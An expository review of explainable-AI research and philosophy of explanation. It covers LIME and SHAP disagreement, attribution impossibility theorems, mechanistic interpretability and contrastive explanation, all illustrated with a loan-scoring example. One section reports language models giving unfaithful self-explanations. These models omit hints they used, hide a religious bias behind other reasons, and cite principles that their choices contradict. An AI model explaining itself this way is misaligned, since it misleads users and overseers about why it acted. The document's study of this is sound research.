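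Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two cases where LIME fails. If a classifier labels photographs as retro because of their sepia tint, highlighting parts of the picture cannot show this. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit and reporting it, so that users know when the approximation is poor.

### Methods that disagree on the same case

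For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or similar tools in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree when they picked out different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. Different numbers alone did not count, since 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

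Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four that use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has 20 inputs compared with seven for COMPAS. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods produced pixel rankings with almost no correlation (0.001).

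Even some of the better scores are weak evidence that the methods agree. On the COMPAS data, one measure was the number of inputs that two methods both ranked in their top five. The data has only seven inputs, so any two top-five lists must share at least three.

The gradient methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages it over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a starting point to the case, agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, and the second measures how much each input contributed to the output. At least some of the disagreement may therefore come from the methods measuring different things, as in the loan table.

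That is a problem because many users seem not to know which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 people in an online study, roughly half of them academics. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. Both samples are small, and the online study used a single model. The result is still worrying because most participants used explanation methods in their work.

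*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that engineers train the model in a way that controls how much its explanations disagree. This makes the explanations more consistent but doesn't show that they are right, since the training rewards agreement itself.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who sees only an attribution from a "complete" and "linear" method cannot, in general, do better than random guessing about what would happen if an input changed. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

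To see why, suppose a model's score depends only on debt, and lower scores are better. Someone with no debt scores 10, and an applicant who owes $20,000 scores 60. A complete method must attribute the 50-point difference to debt, whatever the scores are in between. If the score rises steadily with debt, paying off $1,000 improves the applicant's score. But if the score peaks at 70 for a debt of $15,000 and then falls, paying off $1,000 makes the applicant's score worse.

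The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend like this, as ordinary neural networks are, and to inputs with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover linear models or the lender's table. It is also a worst-case result: it shows that a user cannot rule out being misled without knowing more about the model. It does not show that attributions usually mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, and people do draw the inference that the theorem shows to be unjustified. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

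They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A lender who wants to know whether less debt would help can run the model with a lower debt figure. This amounts to looking for a counterfactual, so the theorem undermines Shapley values as a guide to action much more than it undermines counterfactual explanations.

Retraining also causes a problem when inputs are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs by importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. If two inputs are correlated, one model may rely more on the first and an equally good model more on the second. A faithful ranking therefore reverses between the two models, while a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of them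 or leave the inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is trained 20 times, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The reason on a refusal letter would then depend on chance. They found this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

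Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unstable, which brings reversals below 1 per cent. This is a good solution for a scientist who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It suits the applicant less well, because only one of those models refused him and the average may not describe that model.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, respond to all this by asking for robustness. Because the correct explanation of a black box is usually unknown, they propose testing explanations for consistency. Each method must first give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Then several methods with the same goal must agree. Requiring different explanations for different models rules out some bad methods. Schuster and Boge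 cite experiments in which several techniques for highlighting the important parts of an image gave strikingly similar results for a trained network and an untrained one with random settings.

They acknowledge that consistent explanations can all be wrong, and their paper is conceptual, with no new tests. The requirement also depends heavily on the condition that methods share a goal. Without that condition, the Shapley values in the loan table would fail the requirement merely because they start from different populations. And if models with nearly the same outputs count as similar, Caraker and colleagues' theorem seems to rule out any faithful and complete ranking that passes the first test on correlated inputs. Robustness is therefore better for identifying explanations that shouldn't be trusted than for showing that the others can be.

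### Explanations that language models write themselves

A language model can explain its answer by writing an explanation, with no second model and no sampling. Such explanations are often plausible, meaning that they convince the reader, but they may not be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that they are, arguing that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit these explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that researchers have to measure faithfulness indirectly and that their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

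In one common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as the user's own opinion, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mention such hints significantly more often than other models do. But a hint mentioned in the working can be missing from the final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working and only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so a user who saw only its answers would never learn that it had used the hint. These measurements are rough, though, since two ways of scoring the same study put overall faithfulness at 69.7 and 82.6 per cent.

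In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that nobody had planted as hints, using tasks that included loan approval. They had a language model suggest features of an application that might affect the decision, created pairs of applications that differed only in that feature, and compared the decisions and the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. Where the decision flipped within a pair, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application, but as outweighed by good credit in the other. Because each version of an application got only one response, some flips may have been due to chance, and in those cases leaving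 religion out would be accurate. However, chance does not explain the overall difference in approvals, which was highly significant across 2,500 applications.

Language models are also unreliable at writing counterfactuals about themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict, for instance, whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to edit those details so that the prediction would change. They used small sets of inputs and obtained each model's prediction for every combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

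On the income task, the models' suggestions reversed the prediction 97 per cent of the time, but they usually changed far more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest available value for every feature, including 10,000 square feet and four floors. Such an answer is true but useless to anyone who wants to know where the threshold is. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 per cent, because the changes were now too small. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32 per cent of cases on any task.

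*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Larger models were much better at writing edits that reverse their own predictions, gaining about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and the edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals. The two studies do not really conflict, because staying close in meaning is an easier standard than making the smallest possible change.

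Another way to test a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the choice changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidate answers and say what a rejected one lacked, such as a date of death. He then added the missing fact and asked again. For three models choosing among four options, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not statistically significant with six options or with three other models. In about 32 per cent of the rejections that gave a specific reason, the supposedly missing fact was already in the text.

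The strongest evidence in favour of these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models fall for them less often. Their own test is closer to Kim's definition of interpretability: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observers were five other language models, which predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The score is

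(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent scores 0.3, having removed three-tenths of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and income, explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors.

A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which is some evidence against the claim that language models have no access to their own workings. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and explanations from other models gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a sensible explanation of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

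Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a choice between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

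## The view that explaining a model is a kind of scientific explanation

Philosophers of science have debated what counts as a scientific explanation since the 1940s. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that machine learning researchers have been reinventing this work, and that four established accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks. If they are right, no network is too complex to explain, and complaints about black boxes are about something other than whether a network can be explained.

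Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. It has 18 layers, learned from 41,479 images, and agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time when a hospital tried it out. Nobody could write that network out on a page, but a very small network that produces the lender's four scores fits on one line:

score = 10 + 10i + 20d + 20 × max(0, i + d − 1).

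Here i is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise, and d is likewise 1 for high debt and 0 otherwise. The last term is a type of unit common in large networks. It sums its inputs and returns zero unless the sum is positive. In this model it is positive only for applicants with both low income and high debt, and it accounts for the 20 points that come from the combination.

### Four accounts of one refusal

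On the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law or something like a law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract metals that contain iron and somebody has brought a magnet near it. In the loan example, the formula and the cut-off of 50 serve as the laws, and the applicant's low income and high debt are the facts. Together they entail a score of 60 and a refusal.

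Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for events that laws make probable but not certain. A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so it helps to explain why a patient has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain a network's accuracy instead of a single output. The lender might say that it trained the network on thousands of past loans, so the network's scores are probably right.

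Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the physical processes that led to it and the points where they interact. For example, headphones cancel noise because one sound wave meets another that is its mirror image. In the lender's network, the signals for income and debt travel to the unit, combine there and switch it on.

The new mechanist account is similar but emphasises how parts and their activities regularly produce a result through a continuous process. For example, biologists explain protein synthesis by describing ribosomes, RNA and the binding between them. The mechanism of the refusal starts with the applicant's data, runs through the network's units and connections, and ends when the score passes 50. The explanation could also include the underlying electrical circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for this unless the hardware turns out to affect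 the classifications.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. A deduction from a thousand laws is still a deduction, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the mammogram network is just as explainable as a simple one, and that accuracy does not trade off against explainability, contrary to what DARPA had assumed. People do, however, understand a model less well as it grows. Erasmus and colleagues argue that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that a person can have an explanation and still not understand it.

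### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Interpretability is then the ability to provide such an interpretation, which is more specific than what most authors mean by the word.

Suppose the lender's scores came from a network with a million weights, and its engineers printed every weight for the refused applicant. On the deductive account he would have his explanation. They could then interpret it for him in different ways:

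- An *isomorphic* interpretation puts the same relationship into a more familiar form, such as the four-row table.
- A *local* interpretation covers fewer cases, such as the applicant's own row.
- An *approximative* interpretation gives nearly the same outputs, as "The model refuses people with high debt" does.

LIME's explanations are local and approximative. Erasmus and colleagues also distinguish partial interpretations, which explain the same fact, from total ones, which also restate the fact being explained. For instance, if an explanation of the mammogram network mentions an unidentified variable *v*, replacing *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout gives a total interpretation.

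An exact interpretation can be as hard to follow as the original. Engineers can train a decision tree to match a network as closely as they like, but trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning the tree to make it understandable reduces its accuracy, so interpretation still involves the trade-off that Erasmus and colleagues removed from explanation.

Their terminology makes it clearer what people are asking for when they call a model unexplainable. But it also makes it very easy for something to count as an explanation. A bank that had promised only to explain its decisions could keep the promise by sending the applicant a million numbers. Erasmus and colleagues accept that many explanations in their sense are unsatisfying, and recommend demanding interpretability instead.

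### Páez's objections

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. If an explanation must be a true description that somebody can give, he argues, the thesis is false because the outputs of deep networks often have none.

His best objection is that a network's weights are not laws in Hempel's sense. Hempel required laws to be general and ruled out mere summaries of particular facts, and the weights are particular facts about one artefact, made for one purpose from one set of data. The lender's formula doesn't apply to any other lender, and it may stop being true the next time the engineers retrain the network. Deducing the refusal from the formula is valid, but it isn't much like deducing the motion of a steel ball from a law of magnetism.

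Páez also argues that nobody can verify a network's weights, because its hidden layers are not directly accessible and many different settings of the weights can give the same outputs. This is less convincing, because a lender that owns the network can open the file and read the weights, even though an applicant cannot. Other networks might have produced the same score, but the lender can still tell which one it ran.

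Páez's objection to the statistical account is stronger. Knowing that a network is reliable gives the applicant a reason to believe his score, but it does not explain why the score is 60. Erasmus and colleagues have switched from explaining an output to explaining an accuracy rate, and Páez complains that they never show how details of training could be statistical laws.

Salmon's causal processes carry physical quantities such as energy and momentum, whereas the units of a network pass on numbers, so Páez regards talk of "signals" as an analogy. Real causal processes take place in the computer's chips, but each run may use different physical components, and he sees no way to match them to the steps of the calculation.

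He proposes to stop looking for a definition of explanation and to aim for understanding, which researchers can test because people show it by using what they know. Someone who understands a model can work out what it would have done in other circumstances, or can repair it, improve it or even game it. An explanation can help them without being strictly true. For example, a simplified copy of the model can be "true enough" if it shows how the inputs fit together.

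By this standard, the loan officer who has never seen the table but predicts every decision understands the model rather well, because she knows what would have happened to any applicant with one fewer problem. Her understanding is enough for her job, but it would not be enough for an engineer's, because she could not repair the model.

Páez prefers simplified copies of a whole model to single counterfactuals, and cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that decided a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. Seeing rules helped people identify the factor, but not predict the advice. The result counts against counterfactuals on their own, but only partly supports rules.

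Páez's main example of a helpful simplified model also does not show that a simplified copy helps people understand a black box that stays in use. The example is a short list of if-then rules for stroke risk, which Rudin helped to develop. By Páez's own description, the list was about as accurate as some complex models trained on the same data, so a hospital could use it instead of a black box, as Rudin recommends.

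### Rules that answer what-if questions

Páez suggests that Erasmus and colleagues would have done better to start from the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened to change one of its causes and left the others alone. Buijsman first applied the original, causal form of this account to machine learning, and later developed a different version in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026).

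In Buijsman's earlier account, an explanation consists of a generalisation that links changes in the inputs to changes in the output, and a statement of the actual inputs. The generalisation must give the right output for the actual case and for at least one altered case with a different output. An example that meets this requirement is "The model refuses people who have both a low income and high debt, and lends to everyone else. You have both."

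The counterfactual "Without the high debt, you would have got the loan" describes one altered case and gives no rule. According to Páez, Buijsman thinks a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. People tend to generalise anyway, perhaps wrongly. The refused applicant could easily conclude that this lender turns down everyone with high debt.

On Woodward's account, one explanation is deeper than another if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The rule about both problems is deeper than "The model refuses people with high debt", which is wrong about applicants whose only problem is debt.

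Explanations in more abstract terms are usually deeper. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. For the same reason, "low income" explains the refusal better than an income figure to the nearest pound.

But an explanation can be too abstract, like the letter saying that an applicant "did not meet our criteria." A lender with a hundred grounds for refusal could tell every rejected applicant that they met at least one of them. That would be true but useless to the applicant, because 99 of the grounds may have nothing to do with them. Buijsman therefore wants explanations to be specific as well as abstract, leaving out whatever made no difference in the particular case.

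### Models as mathematics

Buijsman no longer thinks these relationships are causal. A trained model is a mathematical function, and software in general is a specification that many different machines can carry out. Strictly speaking, only the machines have causes and effects. He keeps Woodward's what-if questions and replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the input because a different input could have given a different output, and the function depends in the same way on the training data and procedure. For example, face recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin because the training images showed mostly people with light skin, and more representative data reduced the gap.

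This creates a problem about direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, even though one can calculate either from the other. The height causes the shadow's length, and the equation relating them does not show which is the cause. Similarly, only one row of the lender's table has a score of 60, so a clerk who knows the score can deduce that the applicant has a low income and high debt, but the score does not explain why he is in debt.

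Buijsman answers that software has a built-in order. Any computer that runs the model has to read the applicant's income and debt before it can calculate the score. This gives the right result, though it is a little awkward for a theory of abstract objects to rely on physical machines for the direction of explanation.

It also does not work for every mathematical explanation of a model. Some explain an outcome by showing that nothing else was possible. Suppose one group of applicants defaults more often than another. A theorem about fairness shows that, apart from special cases, any risk score will then have at least one of these defects:

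- It is systematically too high or too low for one of the groups.
- Among people who will repay, it is higher on average for one group.
- Among people who will default, it is higher on average for one group.

This explains why a lender that removes one disparity keeps finding another, no matter how it trains its model. No step in the calculation produces the limit, so the order of the steps cannot give the explanation its direction. Buijsman accepts that the source of direction may differ between explanations.

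It hardly matters to the applicant whether the dependence is causal or mathematical, since the what-if answers are the same. The difference between the model's inputs and his life matters more. Setting i to 0 in the formula gets him the loan, but if he takes a new job to raise his income, a more realistic model might also take into account that he has only just started it. Páez similarly criticizes counterfactual methods that change one input and hold the rest fixed, because they ignore how the inputs affect one another in the world.

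### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside neural networks for the parts and steps that produce their behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that these researchers have advantages other scientists lack. They know every weight, can measure every intermediate value exactly, and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but they do not know what the weights and values do.

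Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in this field only if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include search tools or several models.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from input to output without gaps.
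- *Falsifiable*: a test could show that it is wrong.

LIME's explanations would fail, since the weighted sum that LIME fits is not part of the network.

The conditions rest on the idea that the calculations a trained network has learned already explain its behaviour, and that researchers can extract this explanation. An explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, as distinct from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

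A second small network shows the difference:

score = 60 − 30(1 − i) − 40(1 − d) + 20 × max(0, 1 − i − d).

The second network gives the same four scores as the formula at the start, but its unit switches on only for applicants with neither problem. The statement "A unit detected the combination of low income and high debt and added 20 points" fits the outputs of both networks, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the original one, because the second network's unit stays off for the refused applicant. No test using only the scores in the table could reveal this difference.

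In larger networks, researchers first have to find out what a pattern of activity represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern represents high debt if researchers can read an applicant's debt from it, if removing that information makes the network perform worse, and if copying the pattern from an indebted applicant to one without debt makes the network more likely to treat the second applicant as indebted. The first criterion alone is too weak because a network may carry information that it never uses.

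Neel Nanda and colleagues provided a small but unusually complete example in 2023, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms. The researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nobody programmed a method of addition into it. When they examined the trained network, they found that it converted each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It then combined the angles of the two numbers a and b using a rule from school trigonometry:

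cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).

The constant w sets how far the hand turns for each hour, and the network used several values of w at once. It scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. The researchers checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. The network performed worse when they removed the parts included in the explanation, but not when they removed the rest.

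This explanation meets all four conditions, and the removal test could have refuted it. But the network was tiny. Its task also had a known mathematical structure that the researchers could recognise, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of who repays loans.

The conditions also do not always single out one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, mentions a model for which researchers had produced two explanations that both appeared valid. It proposes choosing between such explanations by qualities such as simplicity and the ability to unify different findings, which it says current methods often neglect.

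Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more detail than steering it roughly. They add that the tools have assumptions built in. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate a network's activity into individual concepts, rely on the assumptions that only a few concepts are active at a time and that they combine by simple addition. If a network stores something differently, the tool may miss it or divide it up misleadingly.

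Finally, a network might depend on concepts that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption, that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think the field can succeed only if at least a weak version of it is true, but they don't argue that it is.

### What an applicant or clerk could do with a mechanism

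Suppose the lender's engineers find the unit that responds to low income and high debt together. A clerk who hears about it learns something the Shapley values don't show, because they divide the 20 points between the two inputs. She can tell the applicant that solving either problem would also remove the extra points. But she could have learned the same from the table, or by running the model four times, without anyone looking inside the network.

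The engineers have more use for this kind of explanation. They could use Harding's criteria to investigate a hidden influence on loan decisions, such as the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found. They would look for a pattern in the network that represents religion, remove it, and see whether the decisions change. A regulator might want the result too, but would need access to the network or have to trust the lender's engineers.

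The applicant has neither the access nor the training to check a claim about a unit inside the lender's network. Even a correct claim may leave out part of the decision, because the lender might combine several models or let an officer overrule the score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations can fall short when the surrounding system is complex. They say they want to explain networks as scientific objects, and that uses such as medical diagnosis are secondary. Like the four-row table, the unit does not show the applicant why having both problems is so much worse than having one.

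## The view that an explanation is an answer to a person's question

A fourth group of researchers starts with the person who asks for an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about how people explain things. He drew four conclusions that he thought most AI researchers had missed: explanations are contrastive, people select a few causes from many, statistics explain less well than causes do, and explaining is a social activity.

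### Why this rather than that

A contrastive explanation tells someone why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), a companion paper, gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead. People often ask only "Why P?" and leave the listener to guess the foil. According to the paper, most researchers on the subject think every why-question has a foil.

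Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Why was I refused?" A full answer has to mention both his low income and his high debt, because neither alone would have taken him to 50 points. Now suppose he asks, "Why was I refused when my neighbour was not?" If the neighbour has little debt but also a low income, she scored 20, and the answer is his debt, because both have low incomes. If she has high debt but a good income, she scored 30, and the answer is his income.

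When he compares himself with the neighbour who has little debt, his debt accounts for the whole difference between 60 and 20, so it is worth 40 points. The baseline for Shapley values is in effect a foil too, but somebody else chose it for him. If he picks a neighbour with neither low income nor high debt, someone still has to divide the points that come from the combination of the two.

The companion paper takes a practical lesson from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who analysed "interpretability"). A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer needs to know only the causes that differ between the two cases. But a loan applicant who compares himself with his neighbour may be wrong about her finances, and a lender who told him that she has less debt would reveal her private affairs. The lender could instead say that someone with his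 income and less debt would have got the loan.

This is a counterfactual explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents counterfactuals as a good fit for Miller's theory because they point to a different outcome. But they are less specific than the answer about the neighbour. If the foil is simply "accepted", his question gives no reason to choose the counterfactual about debt over the one about income.

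### A few causes, in conversation

People rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. The causes of the refusal include the lender's cut-off, the past borrowers whose loans shaped the model, and whatever made the applicant's income low, but he would probably be content with one or two of them. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested how short such an answer should be. A semi-factual states what could change without changing the outcome. In one loan scenario, participants preferred a version that gave the customer's fair credit score as the reason over one that said only "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful". This is still consistent with Miller's claim, since two causes are few. However, the participants were choosing what would be useful to an imaginary customer, which may differ from what they would want after being refused a loan themselves.

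Miller accepts that probabilities matter, but holds that citing one explains less well than citing a cause. "Many applicants like you fail to repay" may be true and may even justify refusing a loan, but it doesn't tell the applicant what about him led to the model's decision.

Miller considers explanation social because the explainer adapts the answer to what they think the other person believes. An applicant who already knows that his debt is high may only need to hear that his income made it decisive. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, conclude that systems should be interactive so that people can ask follow-up questions. People could also do this through a chart that responds to their choices, since Miller does not require explanations to be in ordinary language. MYCIN let users ask follow-up questions but could not adapt its answers to the person asking.

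Miller's evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to each other, and experiments with machines only partly support him. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones when explaining the behaviour of programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. But it also cites a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive explanations did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

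Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed people scenarios with an automated text classifier. Participants preferred factual explanations when the output matched their expectations, and mechanistic ones, which describe how the system works, when it did not. Surprise changed what people wanted, as Miller would expect, but they wanted to know how the system worked as well as why it had not produced the output they expected. Their preferences also depended on whether they picked from a list or wrote their own answers, so such results partly reflect how researchers ask.

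### Explanatory pragmatism

Philosophers call a theory of explanation pragmatic if it gives the audience a role. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience, with non-pragmatic ones, on which it is the correct answer to a why-question. In its example, a kindergarten child asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher can give a correct answer that the child cannot understand. On a non-pragmatic theory, she has then explained the condition, just as Erasmus and colleagues would say that a million printed weights explain the loan refusal. A pragmatist would say that she has not yet given the child a good explanation.

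Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply this approach to medical AI. They note that researchers increasingly regard explainability as dependent on context, audience and purpose, rather than as a "single well-defined property that can be directly measured and optimised". But without a shared definition, people from different disciplines can easily misunderstand one another. For example, if a model's engineers can debug it but patients can't follow it, one person may correctly call it explainable and another may correctly call it unexplainable.

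On this view, the question "Is the lender's model explainable?" is incomplete because it doesn't say who wants the explanation or what they want to know. The four-row table is a good explanation for an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year, but not for a regulator checking whether the scores are fair, because it doesn't show who repaid. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) announced a revised version of the framework by Nyrup and five co-authors, which describes explanation as a "goal-directed, situated activity" and draws on research into how people learn about AI.

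### The question bank at IBM

A company that accepts this view needs to find out what its users ask. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020) compiled a question bank and used it in interviews with 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which questions each kind could answer. They took some categories from an earlier list of people's questions about software that responds to its surroundings, and added three about the system's data, output and performance. The question bank has nine categories, shown here with questions about the loan model.

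| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the lender train the model on? |
| Output | What does a score of 60 mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | How does the model score applicants in general? |
| Why | Why did the model refuse this applicant? |
| Why not | Why did it not accept him? |
| What if | What would it decide if his debt were not high? |
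| How to be that | What would have to change for him to get the loan? |
| How to still be this | What could change for an accepted applicant without costing her the loan? |

The lender's table contains answers to the last six kinds of question, but no information about the training data or how often the model is wrong. A model can therefore be fully transparent in Rudin's sense while a third of the kinds of question remain at least partly unanswered.

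In the interviews, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes, each designer usually chose a product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users asked. They then went through the question bank on cards and said which of its questions came up. Some also ranked the cards by priority. Liao and colleagues extracted 607 relevant passages, which included 170 user questions. The nine categories covered 124 of these questions. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question, including ones about how the system changes over time, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had.

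Users of every product asked about individual decisions, and designers often ranked these questions at the top. The questions tended to follow a surprising result, which fits Miller's theory. But the available tools were better at answering "why" than "why not". One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, could learn from LIME that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

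Designers recalled only three direct questions about counterfactuals and did not rank this category highly. This seems to count against the view that people naturally want counterfactuals, but few commercial products offered them at the time, and users may not ask for something they have never seen. When the researchers raised the idea, designers saw uses for it. One imagined supply-chain managers changing a recommendation to see the effect on cost.

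Performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure, and worried that accuracy in tests might differ from what users experienced. One called a confidence score of 67 per cent "a stupid and hard to use metric". But users did care about the system's limits, such as whether it was good enough for their task and what kinds of mistake it made. Doctors looking for tumours, for instance, would accept many false alarms because missing a tumour is much worse.

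The interviews also support the pragmatists' emphasis on purpose. A designer of a supply-chain tool pointed out that the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next, because nobody can do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. Another designer, who worked on a clinical tool, copied the way doctors look for evidence by showing statements from papers about similar patients. Designers said that users' questions also varied with their expertise, the type of data, the stakes and time pressure of the decision, and whether they were new to the system. Liao and colleagues do not try to say how each factor changes what people need.

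Explanations could also interrupt doctors' work, and they sometimes exposed reasoning that users considered wrong or outdated. One designer described a product as the "victim of trying to be too transparent".

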